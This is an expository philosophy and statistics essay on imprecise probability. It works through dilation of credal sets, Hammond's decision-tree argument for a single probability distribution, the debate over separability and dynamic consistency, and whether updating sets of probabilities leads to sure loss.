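# Dilation and dynamic inconsistency in the dispute between precise and imprecise probability

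## Sets of probabilities and how learning can widen them

Imprecise probability is an approach to uncertainty in which a reasoner may have a set of probability distributions. Bayesianism, the orthodox alternative, holds that an ideal reasoner has exactly one distribution, revises it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Two objections to sets concern learning. New evidence can widen the reasoner's probability intervals whatever the evidence turns out to be (dilation), and the reasoner may come to reject a plan it made earlier (dynamic inconsistency).

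One reason for using a set of probabilities comes from an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that no single distribution can fit both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Another reason is that a precise probability may not show how much evidence supports it. A precise reasoner may well give heads a probability of 1/2 both for a coin it has watched through a hundred tosses and for a coin it has never seen, although it has much more evidence for the first opinion. The philosopher James Joyce holds that imprecise degrees of belief "are the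 proper response to unspecific evidence", a view that Elga quotes and disputes in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*.

A reasoner's *credal set*, written M, is the set of probability distributions that represents its uncertainty. The *lower probability* of an event A, L(A), is the smallest probability that any member of M gives A, and the *upper probability*, U(A), is the largest. For the urn, red has probability exactly 1/3, while blue has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. When the reasoner learns an event B, it applies Bayes' rule to each member of M separately, replacing P(A) with P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B). This method is called *elementwise conditioning* or the generalized Bayes rule.

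Choosing is harder, because members of M may rank two options differently. Under *maximin expected utility*, the reasoner chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the credal set is highest. Offered a bet that pays a dollar on red or one that pays a dollar on blue, the reasoner picks red, because the lowest expected payoff is 33 cents for red and nothing for blue. *Maximality* is more permissive and allows an option unless another option has higher expected utility under every member. It allows both bets, because blue is more likely than red under some members.

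### Dilation

A partition is a list of events of which exactly one will turn out to be true, such as heads and tails for a single toss. A partition dilates an event A when, for every cell B in it,

L(A | B) < L(A) ≤ U(A) < U(A | B).

The interval for A widens at both ends on every possible observation. Some writers reserve the name "strict dilation" for this and use "dilation" to also cover cases where one end stays fixed. Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out an example of dilation to the statistician I. J. Good after he argued in 1967 that free information is always worth having in expectation. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study.

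The standard example, which goes back to Peter Walley, needs two coin tosses. Each toss, taken alone, is fair. But the second toss may depend on the first in some way that the reasoner knows nothing about: at one extreme the second coin always copies the first, at the other it always lands opposite. Write H1 and T1 for heads and tails on the first toss, H2 and T2 for the second, and let p be the probability of two heads. Since each coin is fair, p fixes everything else:

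P(H1 and H2) = p, P(H1 and T2) = 1/2 − p, P(T1 and H2) = 1/2 − p, P(T1 and T2) = p.

The only limit on p is that none of these probabilities can be negative, so p can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The credal set has one member for each value of p. In every member, H2 has probability p + (1/2 − p) = 1/2. The reasoner then sees how the first coin landed.

P(H2 | H1) = p / (1/2) = 2p

P(H2 | T1) = (1/2 − p) / (1/2) = 1 − 2p

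As p runs from 0 to 1/2, both expressions take every value in [0, 1]. The reasoner starts with a probability of exactly 1/2 for heads on the second toss and ends with no opinion, and it could have known in advance that this would happen.

That example is extreme because the ignorance in it is extreme. A milder case comes from a device that statisticians use to check whether their conclusions survive small errors in a model. They take a distribution P and allow for a 10% contamination, so that the credal set contains every mixture 0.9P + 0.1Q, where Q is any distribution whatever. Let A and B be independent under P, each with probability 1/2. Then L(A) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and U(A) = 0.55. To find L(A | B), put all of the contamination on outcomes where B happens and A does not:

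L(A | B) = (0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.225 / 0.55 ≈ 0.41.

Putting the contamination on outcomes where both A and B happen gives U(A | B) = 0.325/0.55 ≈ 0.59. By symmetry, the numbers are the same if B does not happen, so the interval for A widens from [0.45, 0.55] to about [0.41, 0.59] either way. A and B are independent under P, but the contamination allows distributions in which they are dependent. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that when two events are independent under P, any positive amount of contamination is enough for dilation.

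### When it happens

Everything turns on how A and B depend on each other in the different members of M. The natural measure is the covariance

d(A, B) = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B),

which is positive when B makes A likelier, negative when B makes it less likely, and zero when the two are independent. The distributions with d = 0 form what Seidenfeld and Wasserman call the surface of independence. With two coins one can picture it: the distributions over the four outcomes fill a tetrahedron, and the surface is a saddle-shaped sheet running through it.

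Their Theorem 2.1 gives a necessary condition. Suppose M is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. If a partition dilates A, then for each cell B the surface of independence for A and B must cut through M. The reason is simple enough to give here. Take a member P that attains the lower bound after learning B. For it,

P(A | B) = L(A | B) < L(A) ≤ P(A),

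so under P the event B counts against A, and d is negative. By the same reasoning d is positive for a member that attains the upper bound. Mixing the two in gradually changing proportions takes d continuously from negative to positive, and somewhere on the way it passes through zero. A reasoner that is sure of the direction of the dependence, however unsure of its strength, is therefore safe from dilation.

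Cutting the surface of independence is not sufficient for dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld work out the case where M consists of two distributions, P and Q, and their mixtures. For example, suppose P(A) = 0.4 and Q(A) = 0.5, B has probability 1/2 under both, and the covariance of A and B is −0.02 under P and +0.02 under Q. Learning B widens the interval for A from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.36, 0.54], but learning that B is false narrows it to [0.44, 0.46], so there is no dilation. If the covariances are instead −0.1 and +0.1, the interval widens to [0.2, 0.7] if B is true and [0.3, 0.6] if it is false, so dilation occurs. Dilation requires the uncertainty about the dependence between A and B to be large relative to the uncertainty about A.

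Theorem 2.3 gives a sufficient condition for dilation. The partition dilates A if, for every cell B, some member that gives A its lowest probability has d < 0 and some member that gives A its highest probability has d > 0. The two-coin example meets this condition. All the members give H2 probability 1/2, so each of them attains both the lowest and the highest value. For members with p below 1/4, H1 lowers the probability of H2 and T1 raises it. The opposite holds for members with p above 1/4, and the member with p = 1/4 lies on the surface.

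Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that making a credal set small is not enough to prevent dilation when the set is built around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. They consider closed, convex sets that remain the same when one rearranges their densities along the interval, a condition that all the common neighbourhoods satisfy. The only such sets immune to dilation are the uniform distribution alone and the density-ratio neighbourhoods, which contain every density whose largest value is at most k times its smallest.

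A short calculation explains the immunity. Let a be the share of B that A takes up under the uniform distribution. In a density-ratio neighbourhood,

L(A | B) = a / (a + k(1 − a)) and U(A | B) = ka / (ka + 1 − a).

Both bounds rise and fall with a, so learning B can move the interval up or down but cannot move its ends in opposite directions. With k = 11/9, an event with uniform probability 1/2 gets the interval [0.45, 0.55], the same as under the 10% contamination above. Learning an event that is independent of it under the uniform distribution leaves this interval unchanged. Two sets can thus give A the same interval now and differ on whether learning B will dilate it, because dilation depends on the form of the set rather than its size.

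This is a narrow way out for someone who wants credal sets without dilation. When k is greater than 1, no event in a density-ratio neighbourhood has a precise probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the neighbourhood cannot include a fair coin. Another result that Wasserman and Seidenfeld review shows how much this matters. Suppose the lower and upper probabilities of some event E differ and both lie strictly between 0 and 1. If two coins are added, independent of E and of each other, one fair and one with a suitably chosen known bias, then the toss of the fair coin dilates some event in the enlarged model.

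To build such an event, suppose the probability of rain tomorrow lies between 0.6 and 0.8, and a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. Let G be the event that it rains and this coin lands heads. G has a probability g between 0.42 and 0.56, an interval that contains 1/2. Let F be the event that a second, fair coin lands heads if and only if G happens. Before the toss, F has probability g/2 + (1 − g)/2 = 1/2 exactly. If the fair coin lands heads, the probability of F becomes g, which lies in [0.42, 0.56]. If it lands tails, the probability becomes 1 − g, which lies in [0.44, 0.58].

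The same argument applies to propositions other than rain. Anyone who accepts that there are coins of known bias, independent of the matter at hand, must either tolerate dilation or allow only precise probabilities, apart from trivial cases. Dilation is therefore central to the whole dispute, since a defender of credal sets cannot avoid it by choosing a better model. Its discoverers drew different conclusions from it. Dilation can make a gamble acceptable now but unacceptable after every possible observation, even with a small bonus added, and Wasserman recorded that he was among those who could not accept that.

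Levi distinguished a set that incompletely describes one underlying distribution, such as an expert's, from a set that is the reasoner's full state of belief. In the first case, the reasoner can, in principle, reduce dilation by questioning the expert further, but in the second there is no more precise distribution to find.

None of this implies that dilation is common in ordinary statistical work, and noisy data seem to weaken it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld considered an unknown chance of success. They divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal cells, gave each cell the same probability, and assumed nothing about how probability is spread within a cell. With ten cells, a single success or failure dilates only the middle two. By their formula, the probability that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.5 widens from exactly 0.1 to about [0.074, 0.109] after a success and about [0.093, 0.130] after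 a failure. They had no measure of how often dilation affects events statisticians care about, and advised their colleagues neither to worry about it nor to dismiss it.

### Whether dilation is a fault in belief

Roger White made dilation a topic of debate in epistemology in 2010 with a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. You know nothing about a proposition X, but White knows whether it is true. He takes a fair coin and covers its markings so that you cannot tell heads from tails. He writes whichever of X and not-X is true on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "X" showing. How confident should you be that it landed heads?

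If X is true, then "X" is on the heads side, and seeing it means heads. If X is false, seeing it means tails. The toss is independent of X, so the probability of heads together with "X" showing is P(X)/2, and the probability of "X" showing is 1/2. Hence

P(heads | "X" showing) = P(X),

and if "not-X" shows instead, the probability of heads is 1 − P(X). If your credal set allows every value from 0 to 1 for X, your probability for heads goes from 1/2 to [0, 1] whichever side comes up. This is the same construction as the rain example, with a less informed reasoner.

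White finds this absurd. You know that the chance of heads is 1/2, and all you have seen since is a sentence that you have no idea is true or false, so White thinks you should stay at 1/2. By the equation above, a member of the credal set stays at 1/2 only if it gives X a probability of 1/2, so you can't keep to the known chance and also be imprecise about X. White concludes that the imprecise opinion about X was the mistake, and that a reasoner with no evidence either way should divide their confidence evenly.

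Joyce replied in 2011 by denying that the inscription is irrelevant. In a passage that Pedersen and Wheeler quote in *Demystifying Dilation*, he says that one event can fail to inform you about another either because the two are independent or because they interact in a way you do not know. White's coin is a case of the second kind. If X were "Paris is the capital of France", seeing "X" would tell you how the coin landed, and nobody would stay at 1/2 because of the known chance. If X were plainly false, seeing it would tell you that the coin had landed the other way. The inscription is strong evidence about the toss, but you do not know which outcome it supports.

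Dilation seems right to cautious readers on both sides only if evidence can override a known chance. It can, because the chance of heads tells you what to think about a toss only until you get evidence about how that toss came out. The amount of dilation is also less arbitrary than it looks. If you think X has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, the probability of heads dilates to [0.4, 0.6] and no further. Constantinos Goutis, in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld, made the related point that in dilation generally, the probability of A and B together is imprecise from the start, and looking only at the probability of A hides this until you learn B. On that view, learning B adds no new uncertainty.

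White also argues that, since you know now that you will end up at [0, 1], you should be at [0, 1] already, by the principle of reflection, on which present opinion should match expected future opinion. But each member of the credal set satisfies reflection. In the two-coin example, the member with p = 0.4 moves from 1/2 to 0.8 if the first coin lands heads and to 0.2 if it lands tails, and these average to 1/2. The interval is [0, 1] after either observation only because it records the spread of the values and not which member has which. This answers White if the credal set is the belief and the interval is a rough summary of it, although it is still odd to know beforehand that the summary will get worse.

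Pedersen and Wheeler analyze dilation in terms of independence. If A and B are independent under every member of the credal set, then P(A | B) = P(A) for each member, so learning B cannot dilate the interval for A. They argue that the most startling examples depend on a confusion about independence. In White's puzzle, the toss is independent of X, but it is independent of which sentence shows only under members that give X a probability of exactly 1/2. The first independence makes it easy to assume the second.

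With credal sets, "independent" can mean more than one thing. Suppose a thick coin lands on its black face with probability 0.3, on its white face with probability 0.3, and on its edge with probability 0.4. Someone announces the colour of the face or, if the coin lands on its edge, says "black" or "white" for unknown reasons. The probability of hearing "black" is anywhere in [0.3, 0.7], and it stays [0.3, 0.7] after you hear the colour announced for another toss, even though the announcer may be linking the two tosses in some way. The tosses are independent in the sense that hearing one result doesn't change the interval for the other, but some members of the set still treat them as dependent. So an unknown dependence does not always cause dilation.

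This leads them to distinguish proper from improper dilation. Dilation is proper when the credal set correctly encodes what the reasoner knows about how the events are related, and improper when it does not. The two-coin example is proper because the reasoner cannot rule out that one toss determines the other, and the wide interval accurately reflects that. Improper dilation is a modelling error, which the reasoner can correct by adding the missing knowledge to the set.

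The distinction is useful, but Pedersen and Wheeler's application of it to White's puzzle is less convincing. They want to grant Joyce that the toss and the inscription are dependent, and grant White that seeing the inscription should leave heads at 1/2. To do so they rely on the fact that irrelevance need not run both ways in a credal set: learning that the coin landed heads may dilate your opinion about which sentence shows, while learning which sentence shows leaves your opinion about heads alone. In this example that cannot be true of a single credal set. Every member gives heads a probability of 1/2 and gives "X" showing a probability of 1/2, so by Bayes' rule

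P(heads | "X" showing) = P("X" showing | heads)

for each member, and the two intervals must be identical. Pedersen and Wheeler in fact construct the two estimates by different methods, which amounts to using one set for one question and another set for the other. A reasoner is free to do that, but it has then given up elementwise conditioning on one credal set. If it keeps that rule, and keeps both the fair toss and its ignorance about X, heads dilates.

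## Hammond's argument from decision trees to precise probabilities

Accepting dilation as a fact about belief leaves open how a reasoner with a credal set should act, especially when it faces several choices in a row. The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that no such reasoner can act sensibly in every sequence of choices. He derived from premises about behaviour in decision trees that a reasoner must act as though it had a single probability distribution and maximized expected utility.

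### The premises

A decision tree represents a problem as branching paths with four kinds of node. At a choice node, the reasoner picks a branch. At a chance node, a lottery with known probabilities determines the branch. At an event node, the reasoner finds out which of several events has happened, for example whether it rained, and the tree assigns these events no probabilities. A terminal node ends a path and carries a consequence. Any node together with everything after it forms a subtree, which is itself a decision tree.

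The argument concerns a rule that specifies one or more acceptable branches at every choice node of every tree. *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond 1992) explains most of the premises in plain terms. The first, *Hammond's consequentialism*, is that only the consequences a tree makes available matter. If two trees let the reasoner bring about the same consequences, with the same probabilities and in the same events, then acceptable behaviour must lead to the same consequences in both, even if the trees have different shapes.

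The second premise is consistency in subtrees. The same branches must be acceptable at a node whether one looks at the whole tree or only at a subtree that contains the node. Hammond calls this "almost tautological", because a reasoner that has arrived at a node faces only the subtree. But the premise is stronger than it sounds. The subtree leaves out the branches that did not occur, so a choice at a later node can depend only on what lies ahead. This property is called *separability*.

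*Dynamic consistency* holds when the plan judged best at the start is still judged best at each later point it reaches. Hammond does not need to assume it, because his first two premises together have the same effect. His consequentialism requires that choosing step by step lead to the same consequences as choosing a whole plan at the start. Separability requires the reasoner to make each choice by looking only at what lies ahead. Both can hold only if the later choices agree with the plan.

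Economists often use the word "consequentialism" for separability, which is confusing because Hammond's consequentialism is a different premise. A reasoner that makes a plan and sticks to it no matter what satisfies Hammond's consequentialism but violates separability, while one that decides afresh at each node satisfies separability but may violate Hammond's premise.

The third premise, unrestricted domain, requires the rule to cover every logically possible finite tree, including purely hypothetical ones. Continuity requires that if a branch stays acceptable while the probabilities at the chance nodes approach a limit, it is also acceptable at the limit. State independence means that the ranking of consequences does not depend on which state of the world is actual.

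### From the premises to a single distribution

The first three premises yield a complete and transitive ranking of options. Completeness follows almost immediately, because at least one option in every pair is acceptable. For transitivity, suppose a reasoner would take a over b, b over c, and c over a. Offered all three at once, it has to take one, say a. Now suppose it faces a tree in which it first chooses between b and moving on to a choice between a and c. The same three options are available, so by Hammond's consequentialism a must still be an acceptable result. But at the second node the reasoner faces only a and c, so it takes c. A similar tree works if it takes b or c when offered all three.

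The same premises yield the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with a third in equal proportion never changes their order. Take a tree that gives c with probability 1 − α and otherwise leads to a choice between a and b. By separability, the reasoner must choose there as it would in a plain choice between a and b. By Hammond's consequentialism, the result must match a choice made at the start between the two mixtures. Therefore

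a is at least as good as b if and only if αa + (1 − α)c is at least as good as αb + (1 − α)c.

Hammond has to require that α be greater than zero. If a branch has probability zero, the reasoner's choice on it makes no difference to the available consequences, so the same reasoning would imply that every option is as good as every other.

Replacing the chance node with an event node gives a version of Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options have the same consequence in some event, that consequence cannot affect which option is better. Ellsberg's preferences violate this principle.

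These three premises do not yet give expected utility. A person might always choose the option with the lowest chance of death and consider the chance of a prize only to break ties. That ranking satisfies independence, but no utility function can represent it. Continuity rules it out. For trees with event nodes, the value of an option then takes the form

V = Σ_s Σ_y λ_s(y) v(s, y),

where λ_s(y) is the probability of getting consequence y if the state is s, and v(s, y) measures how much that consequence counts in that state. The formula has no separate probability for s. A large v may mean that s is likely or that y matters more when s obtains.

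Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, shows how state independence separates the two. Provided that each state has at least three consequences of different value, v must have the form

v(s, y) = k_s + r_s u(y),

with one utility function u for all states and a positive weight r_s for each. The reasoner's probability for s is its share of the total weight, r_s / Σ r. Within an event E, the same calculation using only the states in E gives the conditional probabilities, which follow Bayes' rule. All five premises together thus give subjective expected utility with a single distribution, in which no event has probability zero.

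### The argument applied to Ellsberg's urn

The example is again Ellsberg's urn, with black in place of blue, as in his original version. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is not, the reasoner bets on red or black, and a correct bet pays 1. The two decision trees differ only in what a yellow ball pays, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Let b be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

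| Yellow pays | Plan if the ball is not yellow | Expected payoff at the start | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | Bet on black | b | 0 |
| 1 | Bet on red | 1 − b | 1/3 |
| 1 | Bet on black | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Under maximin expected utility, the best plan is to bet on red if yellow pays 0 and on black if yellow pays 1. Suppose the ball is not yellow. Elementwise conditioning gives

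P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + b), from 1/3 to 1

P(black | not yellow) = b / (1/3 + b), from 0 to 2/3.

The remaining choice is the same in both trees, and the lowest expected payoff is 1/3 for red and 0 for black. The reasoner bets on red in both, so it abandons its plan in the second tree.

Black and yellow balls total sixty whatever the mix, so when yellow also pays 1, the chance of winning a bet on black doesn't depend on the unknown mix. Learning that the ball is not yellow makes that chance depend on the mix again. This is not a case of dilation, since learning that the ball is yellow takes the probabilities of red and black to 0. A reasoner with a single distribution would not have this problem, because making yellow pay 1 adds the same amount to the expected value of both plans and so preserves their order.

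The maximin reasoner obeys separability here, because it makes the same choice in identical subtrees, but it violates Hammond's consequentialism. In a single choice between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", it takes "black or yellow". When the tree splits that choice into stages, it ends up with "red or yellow". It could fix this by keeping to its plan, but then it would bet on red in one subtree and on black in an identical one, which would violate separability.

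In his 2022 paper, Hammond restated the argument in terms of regret. He starts from a ranking for each event that indicates which of two consequences, if either, is regrettable. The rankings are "prerational" if some rule for all finite trees always leads to consequences that are not regrettable. He proves that rankings are prerational exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and the sure-thing principle. He says that this excludes incomparable options and the preferences in Ellsberg's problem, including those based on a range of probabilities.

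Hammond calls a consequence regrettable when it results from a mistake that the reasoner could have seen in advance, rather than from bad luck. His model is Savage's story of a man who is tempted to order a car with a radio for $93.85 extra, but who would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. The comparison with the urn is imperfect because the car buyer learns nothing between his two judgments, whereas the maximin reasoner learns that the ball is not yellow. Red is then the better bet by the reasoner's updated probabilities, so it has nothing to regret at that point. It has made a mistake only by the standard it held at the start. Hammond can reply that the reasoner could foresee the whole sequence, but this counts against the reasoner only if its earlier and later standards ought to agree, which the original premises already required.

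### Indifference and incomparability

Completeness follows easily in Hammond's framework because he defines preference by which options are acceptable. If only a is acceptable in a choice between a and b, the reasoner prefers a, and if both are acceptable, the reasoner is indifferent. But a reasoner that could not compare a and b, and was willing to take either, would also find both acceptable.

On 9 August 2026, Grilo (2026) posted a summary by the AI model Claude of Hammond's 1988 paper *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, under the same title. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that the theorem shows only that we can represent behaviour as satisfying completeness. He was asking whether we should have complete preferences when we compare our options in the first place. Grilo agreed, and added an explanation from Claude that the theorem cannot distinguish "equally good" from "not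 comparable".

That is right about any single pair of options, but across several pairs incomparability leads to behaviour that the theorem does exclude. For example, the reasoner might be offered pairs drawn from three bets on the urn: red, red with an extra cent, and black. Under maximality, it may choose either option when black is paired with either red bet, but it must take the extra cent when the two red bets are paired. If finding both options acceptable meant indifference, both red bets would be as good as black, and so as good as each other.

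In one decision tree, the reasoner first chooses between a bet on red plus an extra cent and moving on to a second choice, between plain bets on red and black. Maximality allows it to move on, since it might bet on black, and then allows it to bet on red. Whatever colour the ball is, it ends up with a cent less than if it had taken the first bet. The reasoner can avoid this by remembering what it turned down, but then its choice depends on the past and it gives up separability. DiGiovanni's objection therefore defends the view that two options are incomparable, but a reasoner that wants to act on that view without risking such a loss also needs an argument against separability.

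### The case against separability

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives an example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, the losing child asks for another. If only what lies ahead matters, she is back where she started, so she should toss again, and again after that. Machina thinks she can refuse because the losing child has already had a chance. More generally, he holds that a risk someone has borne can affect what they should do next, even if the bad outcome never happened. Ignoring that risk assumes that preferences are separable, which is the point in dispute.

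In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argues that the conditions that lead to ordering and independence can conflict, and that the usual foundations of rational choice fail once one weakens them. He defends resolute choice, in which a reasoner carries out a plan because it settled on that plan. In the second urn tree, a resolute reasoner bets on black and gets the expected payoff of 2/3 that it wanted. By its own initial standard, it does better than a reasoner that respects separability, so it is hard to recommend separability on the ground that it leads to better results.

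Hammond would put whatever matters into the description of the consequences. If it matters that the children had a fair toss, then getting the treat after a fair toss is a different consequence from just getting the treat. Hammond grants that his consequentialism becomes a tautology if anything can count as a consequence. A defender of credal sets could redescribe consequences in the same way, so that winning on black is a different consequence depending on whether yellow would also have paid. The two subtrees would then differ, and the premises would not require the same choice in both. To block this, Hammond needs a reason, which his theorem doesn't provide, why the payoff on yellow should stop mattering once the ball turns out not to be yellow.

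Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, accept reasoning like Machina's about fairness but not about the urn. Someone who abides by a coin toss preserves a benefit that the toss has already given both parties. Sticking with black preserves no comparable benefit and ignores what one has learned about the chances. They would instead give up the assumption that a plan is worth the same as a one-off bet with the same payoffs, which is close to giving up Hammond's consequentialism. In their view, a reasoner that knows an announcement is coming should plan from the start to bet on red. This removes the inconsistency, but a maximin reasoner then accepts a lowest expected payoff of 1/3. It could have had 2/3 by betting before the announcement, so it would pay almost a third of the prize to avoid hearing the announcement first.

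Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, had 157 people bet on the colour of a card before and after learning whether its number was odd or even. Of the 51 who were averse to unknown probabilities, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability. People with Ellsberg's preferences thus seem more willing to abandon a plan than to give up separability, although these subjects did not know when they first chose that they would choose again.

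### Which tree the reasoner faces

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, doubts that the reasoner in Ellsberg's problem ever made the plan it supposedly abandons. Choosing "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" amounts to a plan for the news "not yellow" only if the reasoner expects to learn exactly whether the ball is yellow. It might expect some other report, or think it may hear nothing. Hill argues that dynamic consistency should apply to the tree the reasoner believes it faces. Under this requirement, if one option is at least as good as another after every piece of news the reasoner considers possible, it must be at least as good now, and if it is strictly better after at least one of them, it must be strictly better now.

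The reasoner may think it could hear "yellow", "not yellow" or nothing. It prefers "red or yellow" after hearing "not yellow", and "black or yellow" after hearing nothing. Because these preferences differ, the requirement leaves it free to prefer either bet now. In Hill's example, the probability of hearing nothing is 2/3 and the probability of hearing "yellow" is between 1/12 and 1/6. The lowest expected payoff is 19/36 for "black or yellow" and 7/18 for "red or yellow", compared with 5/18 for red alone and 0 for black alone. These give Ellsberg's preferences, which satisfy both separability and Hill's version of dynamic consistency. Hill proves that a suitable imprecise credal set exists whatever the reasoner thinks it might hear, as long as there is more than one possibility.

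This is a good answer for a reasoner that is unsure what it will learn, but Hammond's unrestricted domain also includes trees where the reasoner knows it will hear only "yellow" or "not yellow". Hill proves that dynamic consistency in such a tree requires a *rectangular* credal set, which combines every probability it allows for "not yellow" with every probability it allows for red given "not yellow". No such set produces Ellsberg's preferences. Hill concludes that a dynamically consistent person with those preferences does not believe they face this tree, and that learning which tree they face can change their credal set.

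For the urn that is hard to accept. The probability of red is

P(red) = P(not yellow) × P(red | not yellow).

In a rectangular set, the probability that the ball is not yellow and the probability that it is red given that it is not yellow vary independently. Their product, the probability of red, can stay at 1/3 only if neither varies, and then black and yellow have precise probabilities too. A reasoner that knows that thirty of the ninety balls are red would therefore have to give up either that known chance or its imprecision about black and yellow, merely because someone had promised to announce whether the ball was yellow.

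## Does updating a set of probabilities lead to sure loss?

A reasoner that abandons its plan in one of Hammond's trees may still do well by the standard it holds later. A more serious charge is that it can be certain to lose money. In betting, a *sure loss* is an outcome that is worse in every possible state than another the reasoner could have had. Statisticians also use the term for a property of updating rules, and someone who uses a rule that is free of sure loss in their sense can still lose money in every state.

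### Sure loss as a property of updating rules

In *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, Gong and Meng say that an updating rule incurs sure loss for an event A when, whatever the reasoner learns, the updated interval for A lies entirely on the same side of the original interval. That is, either L(A | B) > U(A) for every cell B of the partition, or U(A | B) < L(A) for every cell.

Elementwise conditioning cannot do this. Take the member P that gives A its lowest probability. By the law of total probability,

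L(A) = P(A) = Σ P(B) P(A | B).

Suppose a member P of the set attains the lower probability L(A). Then L(A) is an average of the values P(A | B) across the cells B. An average cannot be smaller than every number that goes into it, so P(A | B) is at most L(A) for at least one cell, and learning that cell does not raise the lower probability. By the same argument, there is a cell that does not lower the upper probability when learned. So the intervals cannot all move up, all move down, or all shrink to lie strictly inside the old one. Conditioning can be certain to widen an interval, but *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities* (Caprio and Seidenfeld 2023) shows that no experiment with finitely many outcomes is certain to shrink it in this way, even if no member attains the bounds.

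Other rules do incur sure loss. Gong and Meng illustrate this with an old puzzle about three prisoners, here called Ann, Ben and Cal. One of them, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will die. Ann asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. The guard cannot lie, so he has a choice only if Ann is the one who lives. Let δ be the probability that he would then say "Ben". After he says "Ben",

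P(Ann lives | "Ben") = (δ/3) / (δ/3 + 1/3) = δ / (1 + δ).

Ann knows nothing about δ, so elementwise conditioning widens her chance from exactly 1/3 to [0, 1/2]. The same happens if the guard says "Cal", and this widening under either answer is called dilation.

Dempster's rule, which comes from the theory of belief functions, divides the upper probability of the event and the evidence together by the upper probability of the evidence. If the guard says "Ben", this gives (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2 for Ann's survival and 1/2 for her death, so her chance of survival is now exactly 1/2. It is also 1/2 if the guard says "Cal". The geometric rule uses lower probabilities instead and takes her chance to 0 whatever the guard says. Using Dempster's rule amounts to assuming that, if Ann lives, the guard was certain to say whichever name was given, but the same guard cannot be certain to say "Ben" and also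 certain to say "Cal".

Someone who bets by Dempster's rule can lose money whether Ann lives or dies. Before the guard speaks, the bettor pays 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if Ann dies, which the bettor values at 2/3. Afterwards the bettor pays 0.45 for a ticket that pays 1 if Ann lives, which the bettor now values at 1/2. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the bettor has spent 1.05 to get 1.

Elementwise conditioning avoids this, but it can't narrow the interval [0, 1], which represents total ignorance, if every member of the set gives the evidence positive probability. When the interval for A is [0, 1], one member gives A probability 0 and another gives it probability 1, and conditioning changes neither. Dempster's rule can narrow the interval, though sometimes too easily. In an example that Gong and Meng take from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a boxer fights a wrestler, and nobody has any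 idea who will win. A witness reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule changes the boxer's chance from [0, 1] to exactly 1/2, and it does the same if the witness reports the opposite.

The proof for elementwise conditioning also assumes that probabilities add up over all the cells. Some theorists do not require this when there are infinitely many cells, and then even a single distribution can incur sure loss. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, describe an event that has probability 1/2 overall but probability 1 given each cell of an infinite partition. The cells' probabilities sum to only 1/2, all of it inside the event, and the other 1/2 is not assigned to any individual cell.

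### A sure loss from betting

Suppose again that two coins are each fair but may be linked. A ticket that pays 1 if the second coin lands heads costs 0.49. Its expected payoff is 0.50 under every member of the credal set, so a maximin reasoner buys it. After the reasoner sees the first toss, whatever the result, the probability of heads on the second dilates to [0, 1]. The ticket's lowest expected payoff is now 0, so the reasoner sells it when offered 0.10. The reasoner loses 0.39 however the coins land, and would have lost nothing by not trading. The two trades fit the definition of a Dutch book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss.

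The theorem about elementwise conditioning does not prevent this, because the interval [0, 1] still contains 1/2. The reasoner loses because, under maximin, they value the ticket only by the lower end of the interval, which drops whichever result occurs. The same trade works whenever a finite partition dilates A. Someone can sell the reasoner a ticket on A for just under L(A) and buy it back for just over the highest value of L(A | B). In the earlier example with 10% contamination, the lower probability falls from 0.45 to 0.41, so the reasoner loses about 0.04.

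As before, p is the probability that both coins land heads. If the first coin lands heads, the ticket has an expected payoff of 2p, which is below 0.10 only if p is below 0.05. If the first coin lands tails, the expected payoff is 1 − 2p, which is below 0.10 only if p is above 0.45. So no single member of the credal set makes selling the better choice in both cases. The maximin reasoner sells in both because it uses a different worst member each time, much as Dempster's rule uses a different guard for each answer. Gong and Meng call this feature of elementwise conditioning "overfitting", because the bounds after different observations may come from members that cannot both be right.

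### What it takes to avoid the loss

Under maximality, the reasoner must buy the ticket, since buying is better by 0.01 under every member of the set. After the first toss it may keep or sell the ticket, because some members favour keeping it and others favour selling it. As in the earlier tree with the extra cent, maximality permits a sure loss but does not require it.

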